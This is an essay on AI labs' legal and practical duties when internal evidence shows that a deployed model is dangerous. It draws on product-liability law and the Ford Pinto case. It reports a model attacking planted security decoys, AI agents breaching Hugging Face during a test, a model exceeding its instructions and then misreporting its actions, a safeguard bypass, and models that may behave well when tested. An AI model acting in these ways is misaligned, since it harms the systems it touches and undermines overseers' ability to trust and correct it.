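# What AI labs must do when their own evidence shows a deployed model is dangerous

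## What counts as internal evidence, and what a lab can do to a deployed model

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models before release and keep learning about them afterwards from further tests, monitoring, complaints and their own staff. Internal evidence is what a company learns about its product in these ways, before or without any outside disclosure. Sometimes it points to a danger in a model that people already use. Makers of cars, aircraft and drugs have faced the same situation for decades, and courts have worked out a good deal about what these firms owe the public, but the answers for AI labs are newer and less developed.

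A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. On July 9, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI treated Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity and judged its protections sufficient. Less than eight weeks later, it published a new test result. Its researchers had taken the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and planted decoys in the security infrastructure around them. A model could work on its task or go after the decoys, and Sol went after them in 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The test followed a real accident in which AI agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

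OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that surround Sol in public use, and warned that the 56% figure does not describe normal use. It also believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face accident. The result might mean that only filters and monitors protect the public from a model that tends to misbehave, or it might matter little because those protections are in place, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

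### Where a deployed model runs

A deployed model is one in use, whoever uses it. Most people use one through a public app such as ChatGPT, where they send text and get text back. The model runs on computers the lab controls, and a change the lab makes once reaches everybody.

Labs also sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model and build products on the answers. The lab still has control, but less directly, since it may not know who the final users are. Cloud companies that resell a model add another step between the lab and those users. When Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5 after a withdrawal, it set a date of July 1, 2026 for its own app and API, but could only promise to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

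Deployment also includes internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as deployment within the company that develops the system. The paper predicts that the most advanced models will be deployed this way first. Labs increasingly rely on internal models for engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). These models often have privileged access and are configured differently from the public versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often fix problems once outsiders can see them, but that internal use doesn't expose problems to outsiders. The lab's internal evidence may therefore be the only evidence available about a model that only staff use.

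The last route differs from the others because the lab can't undo it. Some labs publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output, for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall the weights after that, so the lab's most important decision comes before release. People can remove the safeguards from copies on their own machines, and developers have already made thousands of such versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, as its example of a release that the maker could not reverse. The lab can still publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the correction works only where downstream developers choose to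 install it.

### What a model can do, tends to do, and has already done

"Dangerous" covers three things. The first is capability. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, is called the Preparedness Framework. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra, the successor to Sol, was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

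A model's tendencies are separate from its capabilities, and Sol's 56% is evidence of a tendency. Astra is a much stronger hacker than Sol, but it made no attempt on the decoys in the same test. Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on it yet, so cancelling it took nothing away from users. The decision would have been much harder if the same finding had come a month after launch.

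Finally there is harm that has already happened, as at Hugging Face. That accident took place during a test, with no outside customer involved.

The remedy depends on whether the evidence shows a dangerous capability, a bad tendency, or harm already done. If the worry is that people will misuse a capability, the lab can restrict who has access to the model. Restricting access does little about a bad tendency, which can appear even with a well-meaning user, so the lab has to retrain, monitor, or replace the model. If people have already been harmed, the lab may need to tell them. When the concern is capability, the lab also needs to check whether a weaker, freely available model can do the same thing. If one can, withdrawing the stronger model protects hardly anyone.

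### Forms of evidence, and how far to trust them

A failed capability test is usually the strongest internal evidence, because the lab can repeat it and outsiders can check it. But the first result often shows only that the lab cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It reached a firmer conclusion by September 1. Before then, it acted on the weaker evidence by pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

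Tests of a model's tendencies deserve a little less trust, because they depend on a staged scenario, and a model that misbehaves there might behave well elsewhere. A clean result is even weaker evidence, because a deceptive model might recognise the test and behave well until it can avoid detection, as *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warned. Labs increasingly base release decisions on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that these cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. A model can also become more dangerous after passing every test, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

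Monitoring produces a different kind of evidence, which arrives quickly and in large amounts, but any single item is doubtful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for training and internal testing in which automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Putting the burden of proof on continuing is sensible when nobody has time to confirm the evidence, though pausing a training run is much less disruptive than pausing a product.

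Reports from outside researchers tend to be easy to verify, but their importance is harder to judge. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not dispute that this happened, but how much it mattered was an open question. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the bypass exposed no special capability.

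A single user complaint rarely shows whether the model caused the harm, even if the harm is real and serious, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will have many who come to harm for other reasons. A cluster of similar complaints can show whether the model was the cause.

The least formal kind of internal evidence is the unease of a lab's own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Unease is a poor measurement because it has no error rate or test conditions. But staff see things that nobody has yet written a test for, and one worried engineer may be the earliest sign a company gets. The reasonable response to such a worry is to run a test.

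### What the lab can do, and what it costs users

The mildest response is to leave the model in place and change what surrounds it. A lab can rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or add a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. Anthropic added a new filter for Fable 5. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

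The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Attackers who can invent new ones do better. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they are given ten attempts. Models have since become harder to trick. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Filters and refusals greatly reduce misuse, but a lab that relies on them alone is accepting the misuse that remains.

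Restriction goes further, limiting the model's users, features or permitted uses while keeping it available. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a lab can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, remove the ability to retrain the model or connect it to other software, and ban high-stakes applications. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon from the start by withholding it from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restrictions can exempt the people who need the model most. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a lab cuts the hourly allowance of everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Restrictions can also affect legitimate users, since security staff who defend networks want the same functions as attackers.

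A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. It only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. Users keep a working product but lose the improvements, and businesses that adapted their software to the newer version have to change it back.

Withdrawal ends all access to a model. It can break every product built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could lead to deaths in some industries. The disruption grows as more people come to depend on the model, so waiting for better evidence makes withdrawal harder. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as they become more integrated into other products. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12, three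 days after its release, but kept its other models available, so customers had alternatives.

A lab can also warn users or authorities, whether or not it takes any of these steps. A warning takes nothing away from users and lets them protect themselves. But a public warning about an unfixed weakness can also inform attackers, which is one reason to tell a government agency first. If the model's weights are open, the lab can do little more than issue a warning and offer a fix that users can choose to install.

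### Three senses of "must"

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, not because its own evidence had persuaded it to. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it was complying but disagreed with the order. It said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that a narrow bypass should not trigger the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is "must" in the sense of a legal duty, which binds a company whether or not it agrees.

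OpenAI's pause on Astra work in August rested instead on a promise in its own Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A company can make such a promise more specific than any statute and put it into effect faster. It can also rewrite the promise, and OpenAI said that same month that it would revise the framework.

The third sense of "must" is what good practice requires even where no law or promise does. Drawing on cybersecurity, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs keep control over access to the model, set the triggers for action in advance, agree with customers beforehand that access may stop, and prepare a fallback for those who cannot do without it. A lab can ignore a think tank's advice without breaking the law, but people who say that a lab "had to" act often mean "must" in this sense. The three senses can conflict. In June the law required a withdrawal that,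 by Anthropic's account, good practice did not. For models used internally, the problem is reversed, and good practice requires more than the law does. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, touches on internal use, but labs have no standard procedure for reporting publicly on the models their staff use.

### Why court records are a source

Nearly everything known about Sol, Astra and Fable 5 comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI published Sol's 56% in a post about its next model, Astra, and the safeguards it was preparing for Astra's release. It used Sol's result as a comparison that Astra beat. The number may be accurate, but OpenAI decided whether and when to publish it.

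Lawsuits take that choice away through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. In American federal courts, discovery covers emails, test reports, slides and chat messages, with exceptions such as confidential legal advice. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. This often produces a dated record of who raised a concern, who read it and what they decided, which firms would be unlikely to volunteer. Older industries have decades of such records.

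Court records have their own bias. Judges seal some documents, settlements end many cases before trial, and lawyers quote the most damaging lines. Most importantly, people sue when something has gone wrong, so warnings that proved to be false alarms rarely reach court. It also matters whether a statement is an allegation, a finding or an admission. A complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations, which the company may contest. A court makes its findings after both sides have had a chance to argue. A company's admission carries weight because it goes against the company's interest, though its lawyers have usually negotiated the wording.

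## What the law means by knowing, and what duties knowledge brings

Lawsuits over dangerous products often depend on what the company knew and when. A company has no mind, so courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and how to treat a company that deliberately avoided finding out. Under American law, an AI lab that should have known about a danger may have to compensate the people harmed, and one that knew and carried on regardless may also have to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

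### Whose knowledge counts

Actual knowledge, the simplest kind, means that someone at the company was aware of the fact. OpenAI has actual knowledge of Sol's attempts on the decoys because its researchers ran the test. It is harder to say whether OpenAI therefore knows that Sol endangers the public, since it also believes that its production safeguards would have stopped the accident at Hugging Face. A court would have to weigh how well founded that belief was.

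One American judge has considered whether internal research can show actual knowledge at an AI company. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot character. She alleged that Character Technologies built its product on LaMDA, that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in that model, and that several Google employees had researched the dangers to users. Judge Anne Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Google denied having created, designed or managed the app. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court found that Google knew.

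Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a careful company would have known it. Under the American rules on consumer goods (GPO, 2014), the regulator treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned if it had "exercised due care to ascertain the truth of complaints". Suppose 400 users complain that a model gave them the wrong dose of a medicine, and nobody reads the complaints because the lab has disbanded the team that handled them. The law may well treat the lab as knowing about the problem anyway.

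Wilful blindness is worse than carelessness, because the company suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. The leading American case is Global-Tech v. SEB (2011, full text on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its looks, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found no patent, and Pentalpha started selling its fryer. The US Supreme Court held that, to be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha.

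A lab would be wilfully blind if its head of safety thought a biology evaluation would probably show a dangerous capability and cancelled it so that no result would exist. A lab that skipped the same evaluation because it was short of staff would not be wilfully blind, but it might still be reckless, if it knew of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligent, if it should have known of one and didn't. In most product suits the plaintiff needs to prove only constructive knowledge, so wilful blindness matters mainly where the law requires actual knowledge, as many criminal statutes do.

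Collective knowledge covers companies in which each employee knows only part of what matters. *United States v. Bank of New England*, reproduced on OpenJurist, is the 1987 appeal of a bank convicted of 31 felonies for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to add up what all the employees knew in the course of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court rejected the bank's objection that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, and that they cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything.

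The same thing could happen at a lab. The monitoring team might know that a safety filter works badly in Portuguese. The evaluation team knows that the model will explain how to make a poison when the filter misses a request, and the sales team has just signed a large customer in Brazil. No single employee knows that Brazilian users can get the recipe, but under the bank ruling the lab would count as knowing it.

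Adding up what employees knew could establish what the bank knew, but the jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, through either an employee's deliberate choice or "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both, including testimony that a head teller had not filed a report because the man was "a good customer". Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not piece together what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. A lab whose evidence is scattered among its employees is therefore more likely to owe compensation than to face punishment.

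### What it takes to get punitive damages

Every carmaker knows that some of its customers will die in its cars, and juries don't punish carmakers for that alone. The usual test for punitive damages comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but don't have to. The test requires outrageous conduct, caused by an evil motive or by "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also cites a more modern wording, conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk.

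According to Rinkerman, courts in product cases have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn, that intentionally sold a defective design, or that knew of an increased risk and failed to study it properly. The last category matters for labs because a jury can punish a company for declining to investigate after the first hint of a danger.

California, where several of the leading labs are based, sets a higher bar for punitive damages. The plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have personally committed the misconduct, or have authorised or approved it. An engineer's warning that reaches only a team leader may help a plaintiff win compensation, but the same warning can make punitive damages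 possible if it reaches the chief executive. This gives companies a perverse incentive to discourage staff from passing evidence to people with the power to act on it.

### Warning people after the sale

A maker's duties can continue after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so if four things are true:

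1. The seller is aware of a substantial risk of harm from the product, or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

The duty can therefore start with constructive knowledge. Well before 1998, New Jersey's Supreme Court likewise held that actual or constructive knowledge acquired after the sale may oblige a manufacturer to notify its customers. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes the passage.

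*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision by the federal district court in New Hampshire, shows what sort of evidence counts. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a race track. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, in a letter to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the letter to anyone else at the company. Textron's lawyers later told the federal safety regulator that the family and its lawyer had not cooperated.

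Textron argued that New Hampshire had never recognised a duty to warn after a sale, and that Jenks already knew the risk. The judge predicted that the state's courts would recognise the duty, and allowed Jenks's side to present its evidence at trial. He did not decide whether Textron had broken it. But under the ruling, a letter that never left the legal department could still count against the whole company.

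A lab can easily meet these conditions for a chatbot with registered users, because it knows who has an account and it can show them a message before their next conversation. The conditions are harder to meet for people who use the model through another company's software or have downloaded its weights. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan explains that because this is difficult to prove, many courts presume that people heed warnings.

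Illinois's highest court has rejected the duty, and federal judges have interpreted Mississippi and Oklahoma law as rejecting it too.

### Recalls, and the difference between recalling and stopping

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has started one voluntarily, and only if the seller then fails to act reasonably in carrying it out. Bexis (2024), who writes for lawyers defending drug and device companies, calls a broader duty "garbage". Bexis is partisan but cites a long list of supporting rulings, including decisions by the highest courts of New York, Illinois, Kansas and Kentucky.

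The Restatement gives two reasons. Manufacturers keep making their products safer, and a duty to recall the older version each time would make improvements ruinously expensive. Government agencies are also better than juries at gathering data on what a recall would do. California's Supreme Court followed similar reasoning when it refused to hold a company liable for failing to withdraw an over-the-counter medicine. The drug regulator had looked at the early studies, asked for more, and decided warnings were enough in the meantime.

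These reasons don't fit hosted AI models very well. A carmaker has to find and repair each car, whereas a lab can replace a hosted model for everyone at once (though some of the burden will fall on its users). No American agency has a general power to recall AI models or the job of gathering the data, so leaving the decision to the regulator often means leaving it to the lab.

More importantly, recalling a product is different from ceasing to supply it. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described drug companies' duties as a continuum, from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the drug off the market. Ramakrishnan quotes the court's conclusion that a company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that it is "too harmful to be used by anyone". A lab that runs a model on its own computers supplies it again with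 every answer. A plaintiff could argue that keeping such a model online is continued selling, for which negligence law can impose liability, and that the limits on recall therefore don't apply. No court has settled this for AI, but it seems the better reading. The argument doesn't work for weights that people have already downloaded, because the lab would have to get those back.

The Pennsylvania standard is still hard to meet. Very few models are too harmful for anyone to use, and a lab would point to the millions of people who use its model safely. But the ruling does weaken the defence that nothing could have made the model safer. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence law doesn't cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can itself be negligent, and that a lab would risk punitive damages if it told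 a jury it had no way to reduce the danger.

Section 11 covers voluntary recalls, so a lab that chooses to roll back a model must do it competently. If the lab announced a rollback but carelessly left the old model running for some business customers, it might be liable to people harmed as a result, even though it had no duty to begin the rollback.

### When the reporting clock starts

Damages for failing to warn may come years after the harm, but duties to tell an authority must be met within days. The table compares three American reporting deadlines. The wording for consumer goods comes from the federal rules that LegalFix reprints, and the medical device deadline comes from the Food and Drug Administration's reporting rules. The deadline for cars is in Chan Robles' *49 C.F.R. Part 573*. Its trigger is clearest in Carter (1971), *FMVSR Interpretation*, a letter from the road safety regulator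 to a truck maker that wanted 15 days instead of five.

| Product | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product has a defect which could create a substantial risk of injury, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 days of investigation |
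| Cars | A defect "determined to be safety related" | 5 working days |
| Medical devices | Information that "reasonably suggests" that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |

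The deadlines for consumer goods and medical devices run from when evidence arrives, but the deadline for cars runs from when the manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, which tempts it to put the decision off. American courts have tried to prevent this. In a 1987 case against General Motors, a federal judge said that a carmaker can't escape its duties by declining to reach a conclusion about whether a defect affects safety. But a regulator then has to prove when the company should have decided, which is much harder than proving when it received a report.

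Fable 5 shows how much depends on the trigger. Anthropic concluded that the bypass Amazon reported exposed no special capability. Under a rule like the one for cars, that conclusion would have meant that the clock never started. Under a rule like the one for consumer goods, Anthropic would have had about ten days to investigate, and would then have had to ask whether the evidence reasonably supported a finding of danger, whatever it had concluded itself. (AI laws now set reporting clocks of their own.)

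Most of these duties begin well before anyone has proof. LegalFix's *Information which should be reported; evaluating substantial product hazard* reproduces a rule that companies should not wait until they are certain to report. The duty may arise with the first information about a possible hazard, and a company can report without admitting that its product is defective. *Duty To Report Questions*, guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), encourages companies to report while they are still investigating, and CPSC staff advise them to report "when in doubt."

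Drug labels work in a similar way. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) cites the federal rule that a manufacturer must add a warning once there is "reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard. An association can turn out to be a coincidence, so the rule accepts some false alarms. That is sensible for reports and warnings, which leave the product available to people who need it, but the same evidence may not be enough to justify withdrawing the product.

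The rules also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. For medical devices, it can be any employee's. For consumer goods, it is that of the first employee who could be expected to understand the significance of the information. The regulator normally allows five days for the information to get from that employee to the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. Few AI labs could be sure of meeting that deadline without a written escalation procedure.

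### What directors have to watch

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also gives directors a duty to monitor the company. Since the Caremark case of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue on the company's behalf if its directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignored it.

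For years these suits almost always failed, but in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one over safety go ahead. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and worrying reports reached management but not the directors. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had safety manuals and government inspections. The court answered that these didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, which was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

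In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. It let shareholders pursue claims that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash and then ignored that crash as a warning sign. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle. In both rulings, the courts assumed the shareholders' allegations were true to decide whether the cases could proceed, so neither court found that the directors had failed. In 2023 the same lower court held that company officers have a duty of oversight too, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards.

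A lab whose main product is a powerful model looks a lot like Blue Bell. If a dangerous test result could sit with a research team for months because nobody had the job of telling the board, the directors would be exposed to liability. But shareholders must show bad faith, so a board that sets up a mediocre system and reads the reports will usually be safe. Delaware judges are also more receptive to these suits when the company has broken a specific law. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, partly because the shareholders didn't identify a specific law the company had broken. New AI safety statutes therefore strengthen directors' duties as well as the lab's.

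### Is a model a product?

Sections 10 and 11 apply to sellers of products, as does strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Whether an AI model is a product is unsettled in the United States.

Sharkey argues that an AI model should count as a product. Courts created modern product law in response to new technology. Cars led them to let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with, and mass production led them to adopt strict liability. Sharkey would ask whether a thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. That risk is a good reason to hold labs responsible, but it is an odd way to define a product, since a hospital chain can also do widespread harm. A better argument is that a lab, like a manufacturer, creates one design and supplies it to millions of people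 who can't inspect it.

But courts have usually treated a product as a physical article and declined to apply strict liability to services and ideas. In 2002 a federal court refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product in a suit over a stabbing, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Character Technologies relied on this tradition in Garcia. It argued that its chatbot was a service, and that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful speech, as it had defeated earlier suits over music, films and games. It also argued that the public has a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

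According to Rinkerman, Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check, but it will be much harder to apply when the alleged defect is that a model encourages suicidal users, because that design defect appears only in the model's words. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review the ruling.

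Other courts have disagreed about whether apps and online platforms are products. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over some features of social media platforms. That same year, a California state judge held that such platforms are not products but let negligence claims continue.

The California state ruling suggests that labs would gain less from winning this argument than they might hope. Ramakrishnan points out that product law applies only to things a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't cover a model that escapes during internal use or is stolen from the lab. Negligence law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, covers those cases too. In Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI defended itself on negligence by answering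 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before and after release, including on users' mental health.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software unless the supplier is acting commercially. Injured people don't have to prove fault. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. For a lab that keeps control of its model, this is close to a continuing duty to fix it. Products already on the market by that date remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

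### Does it pay not to look?

Ramakrishnan takes seriously the objection that if knowledge brings duties and punishment, a selfish company might prefer not to know. A lab that tests its model creates evidence that the model can cause harm, which plaintiffs can use to show what caused their injuries. It also creates proof that the lab knew of the danger, which they can use to seek punitive damages. For decades, makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation to avoid testing. The temptation may be stronger for AI companies, because regulators require much more testing and reporting from other industries.

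The same logic can give a lab a legal incentive to release a model's weights, even though this is the riskier form of release. If criminals attack a company using a model that runs on the lab's computers, the lab's logs may contain evidence of it, but if they use downloaded weights, the victim may never be able to prove which model they used.

Constructive knowledge covers a company that should have looked for a danger, and wilful blindness covers one that suspected the danger and avoided confirming it. But both doctrines have gaps where they matter most. To prove constructive knowledge, a plaintiff has to show what a careful lab would have discovered, and there may be no standard test for a new kind of danger. Wilful blindness requires a suspicion and a deliberate act, so it doesn't cover a lab that simply never funds the research.

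Another possible reply is strict liability, which would make a lab liable whether or not it knew of the danger, but Ramakrishnan concludes that this might make labs even less willing to investigate. Evidence that the lab knew would still expose it to punitive damages. And because a plaintiff would need to prove only that the model was defective and caused the harm, any test linking the model to harm would become more damaging to the lab.

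Sharkey is more optimistic, arguing that lawsuits force information into the open. Drug companies know that patients may sue over side effects, so they have a reason to keep monitoring their drugs, and regulators can use what they find. This argument is convincing when injured people can tell what hurt them, but less so for a cyberattack or biological threat that nobody can trace. Drug companies also have a regulator that requires them to run trials in the first place.

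The most promising replies penalise missing evidence directly. Under the new European directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not by showing that the company itself was unaware of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill by a group that campaigns on AI risk, would require labs to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the lab. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a lab that caused harm had failed to look for it, or had not hired independent investigators.

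None of this helps much when the possible harm exceeds everything the lab owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a lab worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability the lab loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it some reason, because a jury might clear a lab that took care. Knowledge can even make matters worse, because a lab that learns it has already caused ruinous harm may try something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

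Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require labs to investigate these risks in advance, with independent experts checking that they do it properly. That seems right for the most serious dangers, because a lab that must run a test anyway gains nothing by preferring not to know the result.

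## Records of engineering defects at Ford, GM and Boeing

A lab that runs every test the law could require may still do nothing about the results. Lawsuits and official inquiries have shown in detail how three manufacturers each kept a product in use despite internal evidence of a deadly defect. At Ford, executives had crash-test results that the recall staff lacked. At General Motors (GM), engineers and lawyers had evidence that apparently never reached the chief executive. At Boeing, managers and the regulator knew of the defect after a first crash, and judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until a fix was ready.

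### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 as a car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb an impact. Exposed bolts near the axle could puncture the tank if a collision pushed it forward.

Ford crash-tested Pinto prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the design would meet a proposed federal rule requiring cars to withstand a 20-mile-per-hour impact with a fixed barrier without leaking much fuel. The design failed. In a test at 21 miles per hour, a production car's filler pipe tore away from the fuel tank and a bolt punctured the tank. Reinforced versions passed. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal listed possible changes that cost between about $2 and $10 a car. A package of changes costing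 $15.30 would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died from her burns. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

At the trial, the main witness on what Ford knew was Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing programme. He testified that Ford's top management approved the car knowing that the tank could rupture at low speeds and that cheap fixes existed. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. In April 1971, a vice president chaired a discussion of a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes. Two senior engineers who knew about the defect had told Copp they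 were powerless to change the design.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, less than half a percent of Ford's 1976 profit. Gioia, whose account follows, gives the reduced figure as $6.6 million, but that is roughly the total of all the awards in the case, including compensation. Ford argued on appeal that a jury could condemn almost any design by this standard, because a safer one is nearly always possible. The court agreed that injury had to be probable, not merely possible, but found ample evidence against Ford on that test too. An appeals court must read the evidence in favour of the side that won, so its account is less neutral than an inquiry's would be. But Copp's word is not the only evidence that the crash tests took place and that executives saw them.

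### Why the recall office voted no

The people who decided whether to recall Pintos knew less than the executives who had approved the car. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (2013) describes working as Ford's recall coordinator, a job he took in 1973. He oversaw about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety, and watched incoming reports for new problems. He noticed problems that happened often or had a cause he could trace directly.

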